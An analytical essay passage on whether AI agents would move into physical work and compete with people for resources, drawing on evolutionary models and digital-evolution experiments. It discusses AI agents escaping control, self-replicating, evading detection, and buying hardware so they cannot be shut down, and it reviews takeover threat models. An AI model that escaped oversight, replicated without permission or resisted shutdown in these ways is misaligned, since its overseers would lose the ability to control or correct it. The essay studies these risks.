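Suppose an agent rents a weeding robot for $16 an hour, including power, and spends another $2 an hour on its own compute. It charges $25 for each hour of weeding, but the robot spends a fifth of its time moving between fields, so the agent takes in $20 an hour on average, for a profit of $2. In the market for 600 digital tasks an hour, an agent with the same compute costs makes a profit of $3 an hour when there are 600 agents, so it has no reason to start weeding. The hourly profit from digital work falls to $2 at 750 agents and $1 at 1,000. At that point weeding is the better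 choice, although it is no more profitable than before.

When agents move from digital to physical work, others can soon take their place in the digital market, until profits there fall to zero again. Physical work therefore increases the total number of agents that can support themselves.

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) describes a simulation in which only the best performer in each round could learn. Competition led the agents to specialise in different conditions, but they could enter any niche freely. To do physical work, real agents would need a robot, someone to sign the contract, and probably insurance. Moving from fact-checking to bookkeeping might require only new instructions, so agents would usually try other digital work first.

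The argument that competition would push AIs into physical work is strongest if digital work runs out. There may be a huge number of digital niches, and agents could create more by buying services from one another. Physical work such as weeding might never become attractive if demand for digital work grew as fast as the number of agents. But if the agents multiplied faster than demand, they would fill one digital niche after another until physical work paid better.

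The appeal of physical work also depends on whether customers or chips are scarce. If customers are scarce, an agent can gain by finding new ones on farms. If chips are scarce, it still needs them to run the robot, but perhaps not many. If the price of a $2-an-hour chip doubles, an agent that uses it constantly pays another $2 an hour, while one that checks on a robot and uses it a tenth of the time pays only 20 cents more. Expensive chips therefore make physical work relatively more attractive. They also make it more profitable to build chip factories and power stations, which would raise the carrying capacity for every kind of agent.

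None of this requires an agent to want a body or own a robot. An agent that has to pay for its own compute could rent a robot simply to earn enough to stay on a server. But robot rents could rise as more agents took up farming, which would give agents with steady work a reason to buy one.

Most agents could also stay digital while physical work became more common. Suppose 1,500 agents are breaking even on digital tasks and 15 others are making money with robots. Owners would have good reason to add robot-using agents and little reason to add digital ones. If the number of robot-using agents doubled every year, they would outnumber the digital ones within seven years, provided there were enough robots and customers.

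## Whether AI systems reproduce and evolve as the models require

The competition equations can apply to agents that never copy themselves, as long as owners run more of the agents that make money and shut down those that lose money. Predicting what the agents will be like after many generations requires a stronger assumption, that they evolve by natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, take the minimum conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

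1. The members of a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Offspring tend to resemble their parents (heredity).
3. Some members leave more offspring than others because of these differences (differences in reproduction).

Suppose half the agents on a platform keep asking strangers for money after a refusal, and the other half give up. If each persistent agent leaves three copies, each of the others leaves one, and copies resemble their parents, three-quarters of the next generation will be persistent. If each copy is instead equally likely to be persistent or not, about half of the next generation will be.

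Animal breeders express this as

R = h² × S

where S is how far the parents, counted by their offspring, differ from the population's average, h² is the share of that difference that the offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change. Here S is 25 percentage points. If the copies inherit 80% of the difference, the persistent share rises by 20 points, to 70%. If every agent is an exact copy of the same original, nothing changes, because S is zero.

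### What counts as an individual

AI systems are harder to count than wolves, because a company may train a model once, run thousands of copies with different instructions, and then sell its successor under the same name. The individual that reproduces could be the trained model, a running copy, or the product sold under that name.

| Individual | How individuals vary | What offspring inherit | Why some leave more offspring |
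|---|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Developers train different models | Everything, if someone copies the file | People host more copies of the models they like |
| A running agent | Instructions, memory and tools | Whatever the person or program that copies it passes on | Owners copy agents that make money |
| A company's product line | Designs and prices | Code, data and engineers' experience | Sales pay for the next version |

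Selection among running agents and selection among model weights can favour different traits. The first favours agents that earn enough to cover their costs, while the second favours models that people want to download, even if nobody makes money from them.

The iLands agents meet only some of the conditions for evolution. They vary, and some last longer than others, but they would evolve only if new agents inherited something from the successful ones, such as instructions that people copied. Otherwise the platform loses its worst agents and gains new ones that are no better.

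Product lines have clearer ancestry, since each version of GPT builds on earlier ones. But only a few companies make leading models, so luck can matter more than quality. Companies also borrow from one another, and Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective when lines of descent mix this much. That is true of selection between companies, but individual features can still spread. Similarly, bacteria often take genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that this helps them acquire antibiotic resistance without waiting for the right mutations.

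Some AI systems may have no lasting individual. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler describing systems that call up dozens of models for brief tasks, "with no persistent, unified entity". Such a system might still save the instructions that worked best and reuse them, and the instructions themselves would then evolve. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore want risk assessments to look for a working evolutionary loop in the whole system around a model.

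### Which language models can evolve

Hintze tested several kinds of reproduction in language models. Copying the weights exactly gives perfect heredity but adds no variation, so a model that only copies its own file doesn't evolve. If several different models copied themselves exactly, selection could still favour one of them, but evolution would stop once the others were gone.

Very small models that were rebuilt in each generation did evolve, because rebuilding introduced errors that their descendants inherited. In one experiment, about 5.5% of a model's offspring were exact copies at the start, and an average of 92% were after 16 generations of competition for a fixed amount of computing. In an earlier trial, Hintze had rewarded only the speed of copying. A model that hardly trained its offspring took over because it copied fastest, but its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population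 died out.

Traits that didn't affect success tended to decay. One lineage began with the answers to 100 questions and could answer only 84 after 300 steps, because knowing the answers had no effect on its reproduction. If AIs reproduced without people choosing among them, obedience might fade in the same way, even if selection didn't favour disobedience.

Hintze also let models pass on their weights with small random changes. These populations improved only slightly before they stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most of them died out, but 12 of the 100 survived by switching off their own mutation. Most of the mutations that had any effect were harmful, so a model that copied itself perfectly had more working offspring than its rivals. Once such models took over, the population stopped evolving. If conditions changed, it could then lose to a population that still varied. It could also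 lose to a model that people had redesigned.

Finally, Hintze had a real language model, one of the smallest available, teach a new one. After about two days of work on a high-end chip, the child beat chance on a set of benchmarks by about a third as much as the parent did. For example, if guessing would score 25% and the parent scored 55%, the child would score 35%. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. At the same rate of loss, the grandchild would score about 28%.

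These results make it unlikely that large models will soon evolve by teaching their offspring or mutating their weights. But they don't rule out evolution in the instructions, memory and tools that agents add to a model. These take almost no resources to change, and a copy can inherit them exactly. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), for instance, reports an experiment with evolving prompts. Hintze also did not test whether a model could copy its weights and then train the copy further, so that the copy would inherit what its parent had learned.

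### Selection by competition or by breeders

How AI systems evolve depends on what determines which ones reproduce. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. A company that checks every decision may lose to one that lets its agents act alone, so even cautious companies will be under pressure to give up control.

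Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's influence at people's expense, whatever the AI's motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. The AI's behaviour counts as selfish because people end up with less control. This definition is very broad, since the people in the example might have understood the trade-off and chosen it anyway.

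Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that such extreme conclusions needed a formal model, which could have come from either evolutionary biology or economics. Lo and Zhao have since built such a model.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet most breeds are friendly, because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that the important difference is who controls reproduction. Wild animals choose their own mates. GPT-4, as Boudry and Friederich put it, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild, because developers decide which AI models to build, copy and withdraw.

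They argue that competition doesn't automatically reward selfishness. Airlines compete intensely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it. But they don't claim that breeding makes AI safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could similarly develop AI weapons that were lethal but fully under its control.

The airline comparison works best when the people harmed by a bad product are its customers. The people who received unwanted emails from iLands agents weren't the agents' customers, so an owner could ignore their complaints and keep the agents that sent the most emails. Breeding can protect everyone only if breeders have some reason to care about people who don't buy the product.

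Breeding also doesn't limit how much land or energy a population uses. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of mammals by weight. People cleared land for cattle because they wanted beef and milk, not because cattle escaped or competed with us for pasture. Obedient AI systems could take up a great deal of land and electricity in the same way, and wild animals or poorer people might lose out just as they would to selfish machines.

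### When breeding could give way to natural selection

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried about losing control. In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in PNAS, they distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction and choose the traits they want, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AIs reproduce in an open environment and no one sets the criteria for success. They think the first could turn into the second in several ways.

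One danger of selecting AIs for their ability to solve problems is that they may also get better at getting around restrictions. A cow bred to give more milk, by contrast, is no better at opening gates. Boudry answers, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that chess computers have become far better than people without becoming harder to control. But unlike skill at chess, the ability to write software or find security flaws is useful for escaping, whether or not an agent wants to escape.

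Control may also weaken as more people take part in selection. A company may train a model to be obedient, but once it publishes the weights, others can modify them. Social media companies might favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals might favour ones that evade filters. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that many breeders with different aims are less likely to produce a single selfish type.

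That comparison is reassuring only if people can tell what they are selecting for. If customers always hire the cheapest fact-checking agent, and the cheapest agents run on stolen computing power, the customers are selecting for theft without knowing it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that modifies its own coding agents, is a disputed case. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think this kind of research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, while Boudry points out that people chose the tests. Both can be right, because a small change would make the method more open. If the system kept the agents that earned the most money instead of those that passed the tests, its designers would no longer know which traits they were rewarding.

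Tests can also easily miss rare disasters. Müller and colleagues raise this problem in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), where they argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour. If an agent fails dangerously once in a million tasks, a developer who runs 100,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A million copies each doing ten tasks a day would together fail about ten times a day. Boudry answers that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a single breeder couldn't put the same untested animal in a million places at once.

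Once AIs reproduce without permission, incomplete attempts to remove them may make the problem worse. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an agent are running, and 100 of them have an inherited trait that makes them hard to find. Each month, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hard-to-find ones, and the survivors multiply until there are a million again. The hard-to-find copies make up 0.01% of the population at first, 0.5% after one month, 20% after two and 93% after three. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

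Müller and colleagues conclude that control over reproduction must be complete. They cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. By Hintze's reasoning, exact copies would not evolve, but agents that changed their own instructions or tools could.

Boudry agrees that escaped AIs could be very hard to eliminate, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites is most useful for the period when AIs still need people, because AIs with their own factories and power stations would not depend on us the way a parasite depends on its host.

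An escaped AI might stay helpful for some time because it would start with traits that people had selected. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still behave more like pets than like wolves, because they inherit traits that breeders selected. But Hintze's results suggest that an AI's helpfulness could fade if it no longer affected reproduction.

### Machines that reshape their surroundings without wanting to

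Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has developed Landry's argument in writing, describe a way for machines to take over the physical world even if no machine wants to. They call it substrate-needs convergence:

1. Machines eventually make and maintain all their own parts without people.
2. These parts affect their surroundings in countless ways, most of which nobody plans or notices.
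3. Some effects happen to help the parts that cause them to last longer or multiply.
4. Those parts become more common, and so do their effects.
5. Hardware needs different conditions from people, such as extreme temperatures for making chips and little water or oxygen. Over time, the machines' surroundings become better for hardware and worse for living things.

If one of two data centre designs happens to dry out the land and air around it, its machines corrode more slowly and last longer, so there are more of them to build the next generation. After enough generations, most data centres have the drying design, although no machine ever valued dry air. Ellen compares this to the evolution of feathers. Feathers that helped small dinosaurs glide became more common, even though the dinosaurs didn't grow them in order to fly.

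Instrumental convergence depends on agents that plan, but in Landry and Ellen's account, selection takes the place of planning. Giving every agent a modest goal with a fixed limit would therefore not solve the problem, because the effects that matter aren't part of any agent's goal.

Biologists call it niche construction when organisms change their surroundings and so change which traits succeed. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI agents already do this in software, because a coding agent reshapes the programs it will later work on. If the agent leaves code that suits its own methods, even without planning to, customers may find it easier to keep using that agent.

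Landry and Ellen think intelligence can't prevent the outcome, because a machine can control only a small fraction of its effects. To control an effect, the machine has to detect it, predict its consequences and correct it. Selection acts on all of the machine's effects, including those nobody measures. Ellen adds that as machines become more complex, they can control a smaller share of their effects.

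### How quickly selection could do this

Landry and Ellen's argument starts with machines that no longer need people, and current machines are far from that point. People still decide which hardware to build, and they tend to adapt it to its surroundings rather than change the surroundings to suit it. For example, NVIDIA's warm-coolant racks suit hot climates, and a chip factory cleans only the air in its own rooms. Adapting the hardware would often take fewer resources for machines that designed their own, too.

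Selection also favours a change only if the machines that cause it benefit more than their rivals. If a data centre dries the air for 50 kilometres around it, every other data centre in that area benefits equally, so the drying design gains no advantage. Selection could favour dry air inside a building much more easily than a dry continent or an atmosphere without oxygen.

Large changes can still happen as by-products. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many organisms. The oxygen was a waste product of photosynthesis, which had spread because it gave the cyanobacteria energy. A growing population of machines could heat its surroundings or cover the land with solar panels without any selection for hot or barren land. This is a simpler route to the outcome that Landry and Ellen fear, and people could foresee it.

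The speed of selection depends on the advantage and on the time between generations. If one type multiplies faster than another by a factor of 1 + s in each generation, it grows from 1% to 99% of the population in

ln(9,801) / ln(1 + s)

generations. The number 9,801 is 99 × 99, because the ratio between the two types has to go from 1:99 to 99:1. With a 10% advantage, this takes 96 generations.

| Time between generations | Time to grow from 1% to 99% |
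|---|---|
| Six months, like some model releases | 48 years |
| One month | 8 years |
| 15 minutes, about the time it takes to copy a large model | 1 day |

The last row applies only if old copies shut down as quickly as new ones start, since the hardware limits their total number. Software could evolve very quickly, but the buildings and machines in Landry and Ellen's argument would not. Suppose a fifth of ordinary machines fail each year, but only a sixth of those with a design that keeps the air dry, and each machine leads to 0.2 new ones a year on average. The drying design then has a yearly advantage of about 3.3%, so it takes roughly 280 years to spread from 1% of machines to 99%. A complex trait that needed several such changes, one after another, could take thousands of years.

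Engineers would probably redesign the machines hundreds of times before then, and might remove the drying effect by accident. Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that intelligent machines that had escaped human control would have little reason to put up with slow trial and error when they could plan their own improvements.

Foresight can also make evolution faster. Müller and colleagues warn that AIs could inherit what their predecessors had learned and design useful changes instead of waiting for random ones, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Selection between AIs would continue even if each one planned ahead. If some lineages planned to expand and others to stay small, the expanding ones would become more common.

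The main disagreement is over whether restraint could last. In an online exchange with Ellen, a critic argued that AIs could have something like an instinct against pollution, or a culture that protected living things, and gave the example of India's sacred cows, which many people there refuse to eat even though they could use the meat. Ellen replied that this tradition is only a few thousand years old, that cows and people need similar surroundings, and that almost every machine would have to show the same restraint for people to survive.

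Ellen's last point does not account for enforcement. If 99% of the machines wanted to protect a forest, they could stop the other 1% from clearing it, just as police can protect a park that some people would like to build on. They could measure the forest's temperature, water and air and act when these began to change, without tracking every effect of every machine. The changes that threaten human life are large, and large changes are usually the easiest to detect. This protection could still fail if the protectors became a minority or stopped caring about the forest, so they would have to act while they were still the majority.

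## Experiments on digital populations under scarcity

Researchers have run populations of competing programs since about 1990, so there is some evidence on what software does when resources run short. But an experiment can test whether AIs without bodies would stay digital only if its agents could gain by getting something from the physical world. If they can't, their staying digital doesn't show that they would do so when they had a reason and a way to leave.

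### Parasites in a block of memory

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a world of self-copying programs. Ray, a biologist, set aside a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions and put in one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. The programs took turns using the processor. Ray compared processor time to energy and memory to space. Once the memory was 80% full, a "reaper" began deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors. The programs' code also mutated at random.

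The first program's descendants filled the memory after about 400,000 instructions, when there were some 375 of them. Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. One was 45 instructions long. It arose because a change to a single bit made a program treat a marker in its middle as its end, so it copied only the first part of itself and left out the copying routine. The resulting short program couldn't reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run one another's code, so it used a neighbour's routine.

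The parasite did not harm its hosts directly, but it competed with them for memory and processor time, and its small size gave it an advantage. When parasites became too common, many died because they had no host within reach, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey often do. Some hosts later evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved ways to overcome it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, took over the processor time of any parasite that tried to use them.

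Ray also switched off mutation to study competition alone. A program that needed about 40% more instructions than normal to copy itself died out within a million instructions when competing with an efficient rival. In another trial, he started with 20 sizes of self-copying program, and only the eight smallest remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the trial with the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite. This is a single comparison, but it fits the idea that natural enemies can protect weaker competitors.

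Tierra's programs couldn't add memory or speed up the processor, so they could do better only by taking these scarce resources from one another or by needing less of them. Ray ran the programs on a simulated computer, partly because programs that evolved in the machine code of real computers might become viruses that were hard to remove. The real computer treated Tierra's programs only as data, like a document in a word processor. This made the experiment safe, but it also means that Tierra can't show whether evolving software would spread to more hardware if it had the chance.

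### Nine ways to make a living

In a later system, Avida, programs can speed up their reproduction by doing calculations. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* describes Avida as the most widely used software for digital evolution research. In 2004, Chow, Wilke and colleagues used it to test whether several limited resources would lead one kind of program to split into several (*Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*).

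Chow and colleagues provided nine resources, each of which rewarded a different logical operation, such as NOT or AND. The reward for an operation fell as more programs performed it, and recovered as new resources flowed in. Every run had 3,000 programs, all descended from a simple ancestor that could perform none of the nine operations. They varied the inflow rate about a millionfold and ran the experiment 25 times at each rate. They counted each group of programs closely related by descent as a species.

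Variety was greatest at intermediate inflows. Runs with an inflow of 10 units per time step ended with about 3.5 species on average, while those with 0.1 units stayed close to one. The number fell again when resources were very plentiful. At the lowest inflows, the rewards were too small to make extra calculations worthwhile. At the highest, every program could get all it could use of the easy resources, so the program that copied itself fastest won. This agrees with the competition equations, which predict that a larger supply can reduce variety.

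At intermediate resource levels, rare species had an advantage because few others used their resources. Chow and colleagues tested this in a run with six species, the most in any of their runs. They removed each species in turn and put a few members back, and the species recovered every time.

Nine resources could in theory have supported nine specialists. Chow's thesis, *Speciation in Digital Organisms* (2005), explains why no run came close. Some operations are so easy that organisms benefit from adding them even when many other organisms already perform them, which leaves fewer openings for new species. Other operations are difficult enough that the reward may be too small to make them worthwhile. The hardest, which tests whether two inputs are equal, usually evolves only if its reward is very high. Chow also made some runs twice as long, and the average number of species didn't rise further.

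In Avida, programs spread into new kinds of work when the old kinds became crowded, much as AI agents might move from fact-checking to weeding. But we can't infer from this whether digital agents would take up physical work, because all nine kinds of work were calculations and no program could increase the inflow of resources.

### Copying without raw materials

Evolution in these systems tends to stall. According to Taylor's *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2014), each run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which new variations no longer affected survival. Taylor suggests that one reason is a lack of competition for matter. A rabbit has to find the material for its offspring, but a program in Tierra or Avida can make a copy "out of thin air", using space and time but no raw materials.

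Without competition for matter, organisms have no reason to eat one another. A Tierran program could run a neighbour's code but couldn't take instructions from it to build its own offspring. Taylor argues that this weakened the pressure to evolve better weapons and defences. It also made the species less dependent on one another. In nature, one species' waste or dead bodies feed another, so each new species creates openings for more.

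This is a plausible explanation, but Taylor lists several others. The programs could interact only in ways the designers had provided, their basic structure couldn't evolve, their surroundings did almost nothing, and their populations were small, at most about 12,000. To find out how much competition for matter contributes, someone would have to run otherwise identical worlds with and without it.

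The difference also limits what we can learn about AI agents from Tierra. It is a reasonable model of software inside a data centre that somebody else builds and maintains, but it leaves out competition for the materials to build more data centres.

### A world where matter is scarce

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated a world in which agents compete for matter. The agents live on a grid of up to about a million cells and need water, energy and "biomass". The total amount of biomass never changes. Every agent needs a fixed amount to exist and must collect more before it can reproduce, and a dead agent's biomass stays where the agent died. A small neural network controls each agent, and each child inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's network. The agents have no goals or rewards beyond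 surviving long enough to reproduce.

In one set of runs, the world was a beach beside an ocean. Early agents that wandered onto land couldn't find their way back to the water, so they died there and left their biomass behind. Biomass gradually built up on land as the ocean ran out of it. On a mid-sized grid, all four populations without a sense of direction died out within 185,000 time steps, while all four with a built-in compass survived for the full two million. Some of the surviving 

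populations' agents had evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the water, a behavior Bejjani and colleagues call "mining".

Agents also evolved to prey on one another. In an all-ocean world, agents that could see their surroundings attacked less often than blind ones, but on the largest grid they killed about three times as many victims per attack. They could then eat what their victims carried, and they were also better at finding food. The largest grid supported an average of 63,198 agents with vision and 22,788 without.

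We would expect predation and mining if Taylor's argument were right, but they don't confirm it, because the designers gave the agents the ability to attack and eat from the start. The populations were also much larger than in Tierra or Avida, and size itself had a strong effect. In 192 runs of the beach world, populations on a small grid died out at about 25 times the rate of those on a grid 16 times larger.

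The beach is a useful analogy for how digital agents might begin to use physical resources. Despite scarcity in the water, going onto land was worthwhile only for agents that could find their way back. Agents without a compass went there and died. Similarly, an AI agent that runs short of chips may gain nothing from a copper mine unless it can hire competent people or control suitable machines. The analogy is limited because the simulated land is as digital as the simulated water, and the agents had simulated bodies from the beginning, so they never had to decide whether to get one.

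### Markets that select language-model agents

Language models are closer to the agents in the claim that AIs would stay digital, since they can plan, trade and follow instructions. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, put 20 of them at a time into a small market for arithmetic. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per round for submitting an answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one that had a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions.

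In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% at the start to 94% after 25 rounds. In the other version, wrong answers were free, but each word fragment the model wrote cost one unit. Average use fell from 309 to 160 fragments per answer, and accuracy fell to 10%. The average agent was still losing 60 units a round, and the market stayed full only because the researchers kept adding new agents.

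Nobody had told the agents how the market paid, and they had no memory and received no feedback, so the changes came from selection among instructions rather than planning by the agents. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents and chose parents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which could be due to chance or to the way the model reworded instructions. The fall to 10% is more striking because accuracy had, if anything, drifted upward without selection.

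Longer answers were usually more accurate, so selection on price also changed accuracy, which had no price in that market. Similarly, if markets favoured agents with low electricity bills, they might also favour agents that got their own solar panels, even if no agent had been told to want them. But the agents in this experiment could only submit answers, so none of them could have bought anything.

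*The Energy Society* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents spend energy to work and earn it by completing jobs. When the researchers cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, while three small models lasted to the end. This fits the rule that the competitor able to survive on the fewest resources tends to win. Some agents did better than they had with 12 jobs, possibly because a shorter list took less energy to consider.

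### When running out no longer matters

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, gave agents more freedom. Each of their 24 main simulations had six agents, which could send messages, give one another energy and vote for a leader. An agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day plus 0.08 for each use of its model. When its energy ran out, it stopped for good. The only new energy came from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

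The main comparison used twelve of the simulations. In six, the elected leader decided who could work on the puzzles, and in the other six the system chose at random. Leaders who had this power often chose themselves, and inequality in work and energy was 0.085 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But more of the available work was taken up, and the longest periods without work were shorter.

The agents in these twelve simulations started with 2,736 units and solved only 62 puzzles, which earned them another 944. At their average rate of spending, an agent with no income would have lasted about eight days, but the average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days. Some survived longer because others helped them. Of the 86 gifts and loans, 34 went to agents that didn't have enough units for the next day's charge, and 30 of those agents were still running after it.

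In four more simulations, Zhang and Shang made energy purely symbolic. Agents could still see their balances and give energy away, but running out had no effect. They made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching simulations where energy mattered. But they still competed for the puzzles, contesting 89 elections and making 36 promises of access to work, even though they no longer needed the energy it provided.

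If that result holds up, it weakens the idea that agents compete only for what they need to keep running. But language models may try to win any election or game they are placed in because their training data contains so much text about both. The sample was also very small. Nearly all of the fall in transfers came from two simulations with GPT models, and the whole increase in promises came from two with DeepSeek models, so the results may only reflect differences in how particular models behave.

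These agents could get more energy only from the puzzles or from one another. Their competition stayed digital because the simulation contained nothing else. They couldn't, for example, buy a generator or hire somebody to add a fourth puzzle.

### Too many agents for the chargers

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven small language models that shared a resource with room for one to six users. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. Those that tried won if there was room for all of them; otherwise, those that held back won. The agents saw how many had tried in recent rounds, but not the limit.

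Each agent used its model to forecast demand. Johnson gave each agent a starting tendency to follow its forecast or do the opposite. In some versions the agents adjusted these tendencies as they learned, and in one version they also formed groups with others like themselves. Each version ran 20 times at each capacity, for 500 rounds.

When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, diverse agents that could learn overloaded it more often than agents that decided by independent, weighted coin flips. When there was more room, the learning agents almost never overloaded it. Forming groups reduced overloads when the resource was very scarce and slightly increased them when it was plentiful. Groups explain much of the difference between scarcity and plenty. The seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, and a group of three fits easily into a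 resource with room for five but overloads one with room for two.

The coin flips had an unfair advantage, however, because Johnson set each agent's chance of trying to the capacity divided by the number of agents, and the learning agents didn't know either number. With room for one user, seven agents flipping these coins overload the resource about 26% of the time. The learning agents that formed groups overloaded it 91.5% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the missing information, and part from the tendencies that Johnson assigned. Agents that oppose their forecasts try to get in when they expect a crowd, and two of them are enough to overload a resource with room for one.

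Larger models have this problem too. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found that language-model agents in a similar game often did worse than coin flips, and that more capable agents caused more failures. According to Johnson, the models included GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind today's best.

Johnson gives the example of seven electric cars that share two charging stations. With five stations, most of the cars would have room, and learning would help instead of hurting. In the experiment, only the researcher could change the number of places. It therefore didn't test whether agents like the cars would jointly pay for a third station, which matters for the claim that AIs without bodies would stay digital.

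### An experiment that could test the claim

A direct test would give agents money, a choice of digital and physical things to buy, and enough time for either kind of purchase to pay off. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes part of such a setup, a simulated town with 100 language-model agents and 735 places that sell things at listed prices. The agents can take 19 kinds of action, such as buying food, starting a shift and paying one another. To test the claim, researchers would need to add chips, power and robots to what the agents can buy.

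Suppose each simulation has 20 agents that sell digital work and run on rented chips. Using the prices from earlier examples, their options could be:

| Option | Price | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rent another chip | $730 a month | More capacity for digital work |
| Buy a chip with its share of a data centre | $38,000, plus $73 a month for electricity | The same capacity without the rent |
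| Pay a person | $25 an hour | Physical work that the agent can sell |
| Rent a robot | $16 an hour | Physical work that the agent can sell |
| Buy a robot | $30,000, plus upkeep | Physical work, and a body if the agent controls the robot continuously |

The researchers would then make digital resources scarcer, step by step. An agent that rents a chip for $730 a month would save $657 a month by buying its own, and would need 58 months to recover the price, nearly the whole life of a server. If the rent doubled, it would need only 27 months. The researchers could also cut the number of digital jobs, as in *The Energy Society*, or raise what farmers pay for weeding.

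The main outcome would be the physical share of spending,

φ = spending on physical options / all spending beyond basic running costs

where the physical options are everything in the table except renting a chip. The staying-digital claim predicts that φ will stay close to zero however profitable those options become. An agent that cares only about its return should switch as soon as a physical option pays better, provided the risks are equal. If agents switch only when physical options return, say, eight percentage points more, that difference measures how strongly they prefer to stay digital.

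A high φ wouldn't show that agents want bodies, because they could spend everything on data centres. The researchers would also record whether any agent bought a robot and kept controlling it.

The agents' goals would matter a lot. If researchers tell an agent to make money and show it a list of returns, it will probably choose the highest, which would be no surprise. An agent whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible makes a better test, because it has to work out that owning a chip leads to more proofs. Another group of agents could have a task that ends after a week, which should give them little reason to invest. Some simulations could use neutral names for the options, as Zhang and Shang did for political terms, to check that agents respond to the returns and not to words like "robot".

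A second version could test selection by replacing bankrupt agents with copies of successful ones, as Pilgrim and colleagues did. Physical spending might then spread even if most agents began with no interest in it. This version would also need a comparison group with random replacement. In both versions, each simulation counts as one observation because its agents influence one another. Running 20 or more simulations for each condition would be much more convincing than running two or three.

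A simulation still can't show what agents would do with real money, especially if they realise that the robots are imaginary. *OpenLife* (2026) comes closer by reporting on six language-model agents with memory, internet access, budgets and a way to pay for things. They had been running in the real world for about twelve weeks and had earned their first outside income. But nobody controls prices in the real world, so if such agents bought nothing physical, perhaps they couldn't afford it or hadn't thought of it.

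A simple simulation also leaves out a reason real agents would have to buy hardware, which is the risk of being shut down. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent depends on a particular host or account, and that shutting down its server can disable it however much money it has. An agent might therefore pay extra for a machine that no cloud company could switch off. Researchers could test this by varying the risk of losing an account while keeping the price of compute the same.

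For safety, a person could review every order before it was paid for. The order would show that an agent had tried to buy a robot, so the researchers wouldn't have to deliver one. But agents with memory would soon stop ordering things that never arrived, so a long experiment would have to deliver some harmless purchases, such as solar panels.

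## Would AIs and humans compete for the same resources?

An agent that bought solar panels would compete with people only if it put them on land that people wanted, or if making them used metal or factory time that people needed for something else. AIs could therefore own much of the physical world without being our rivals, depending on how much the resources they need overlap with the ones we need.

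### The case for separate niches

One argument is that computers don't need most of what people value, such as mild weather, fertile soil, fresh water and clean air. A computer with closed-loop cooling can do without nearly all of these, and the best place for its solar panels is sunny, dry land where crops grow badly and few people live.

Rough figures support this. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. A solar farm for one of the one-kilowatt agents described earlier takes up 100 to 200 square metres, so 10 to 20 agents need as much land as growing one person's food. If farmland limited the human population and the panels replaced crops, the competition coefficient for an agent's effect on people would be between 0.05 and 0.1. If the panels went in the Sahara instead, the coefficient would be close to zero. The Sahara covers about nine million square kilometres,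 enough to power 45 to 90 billion of these agents.

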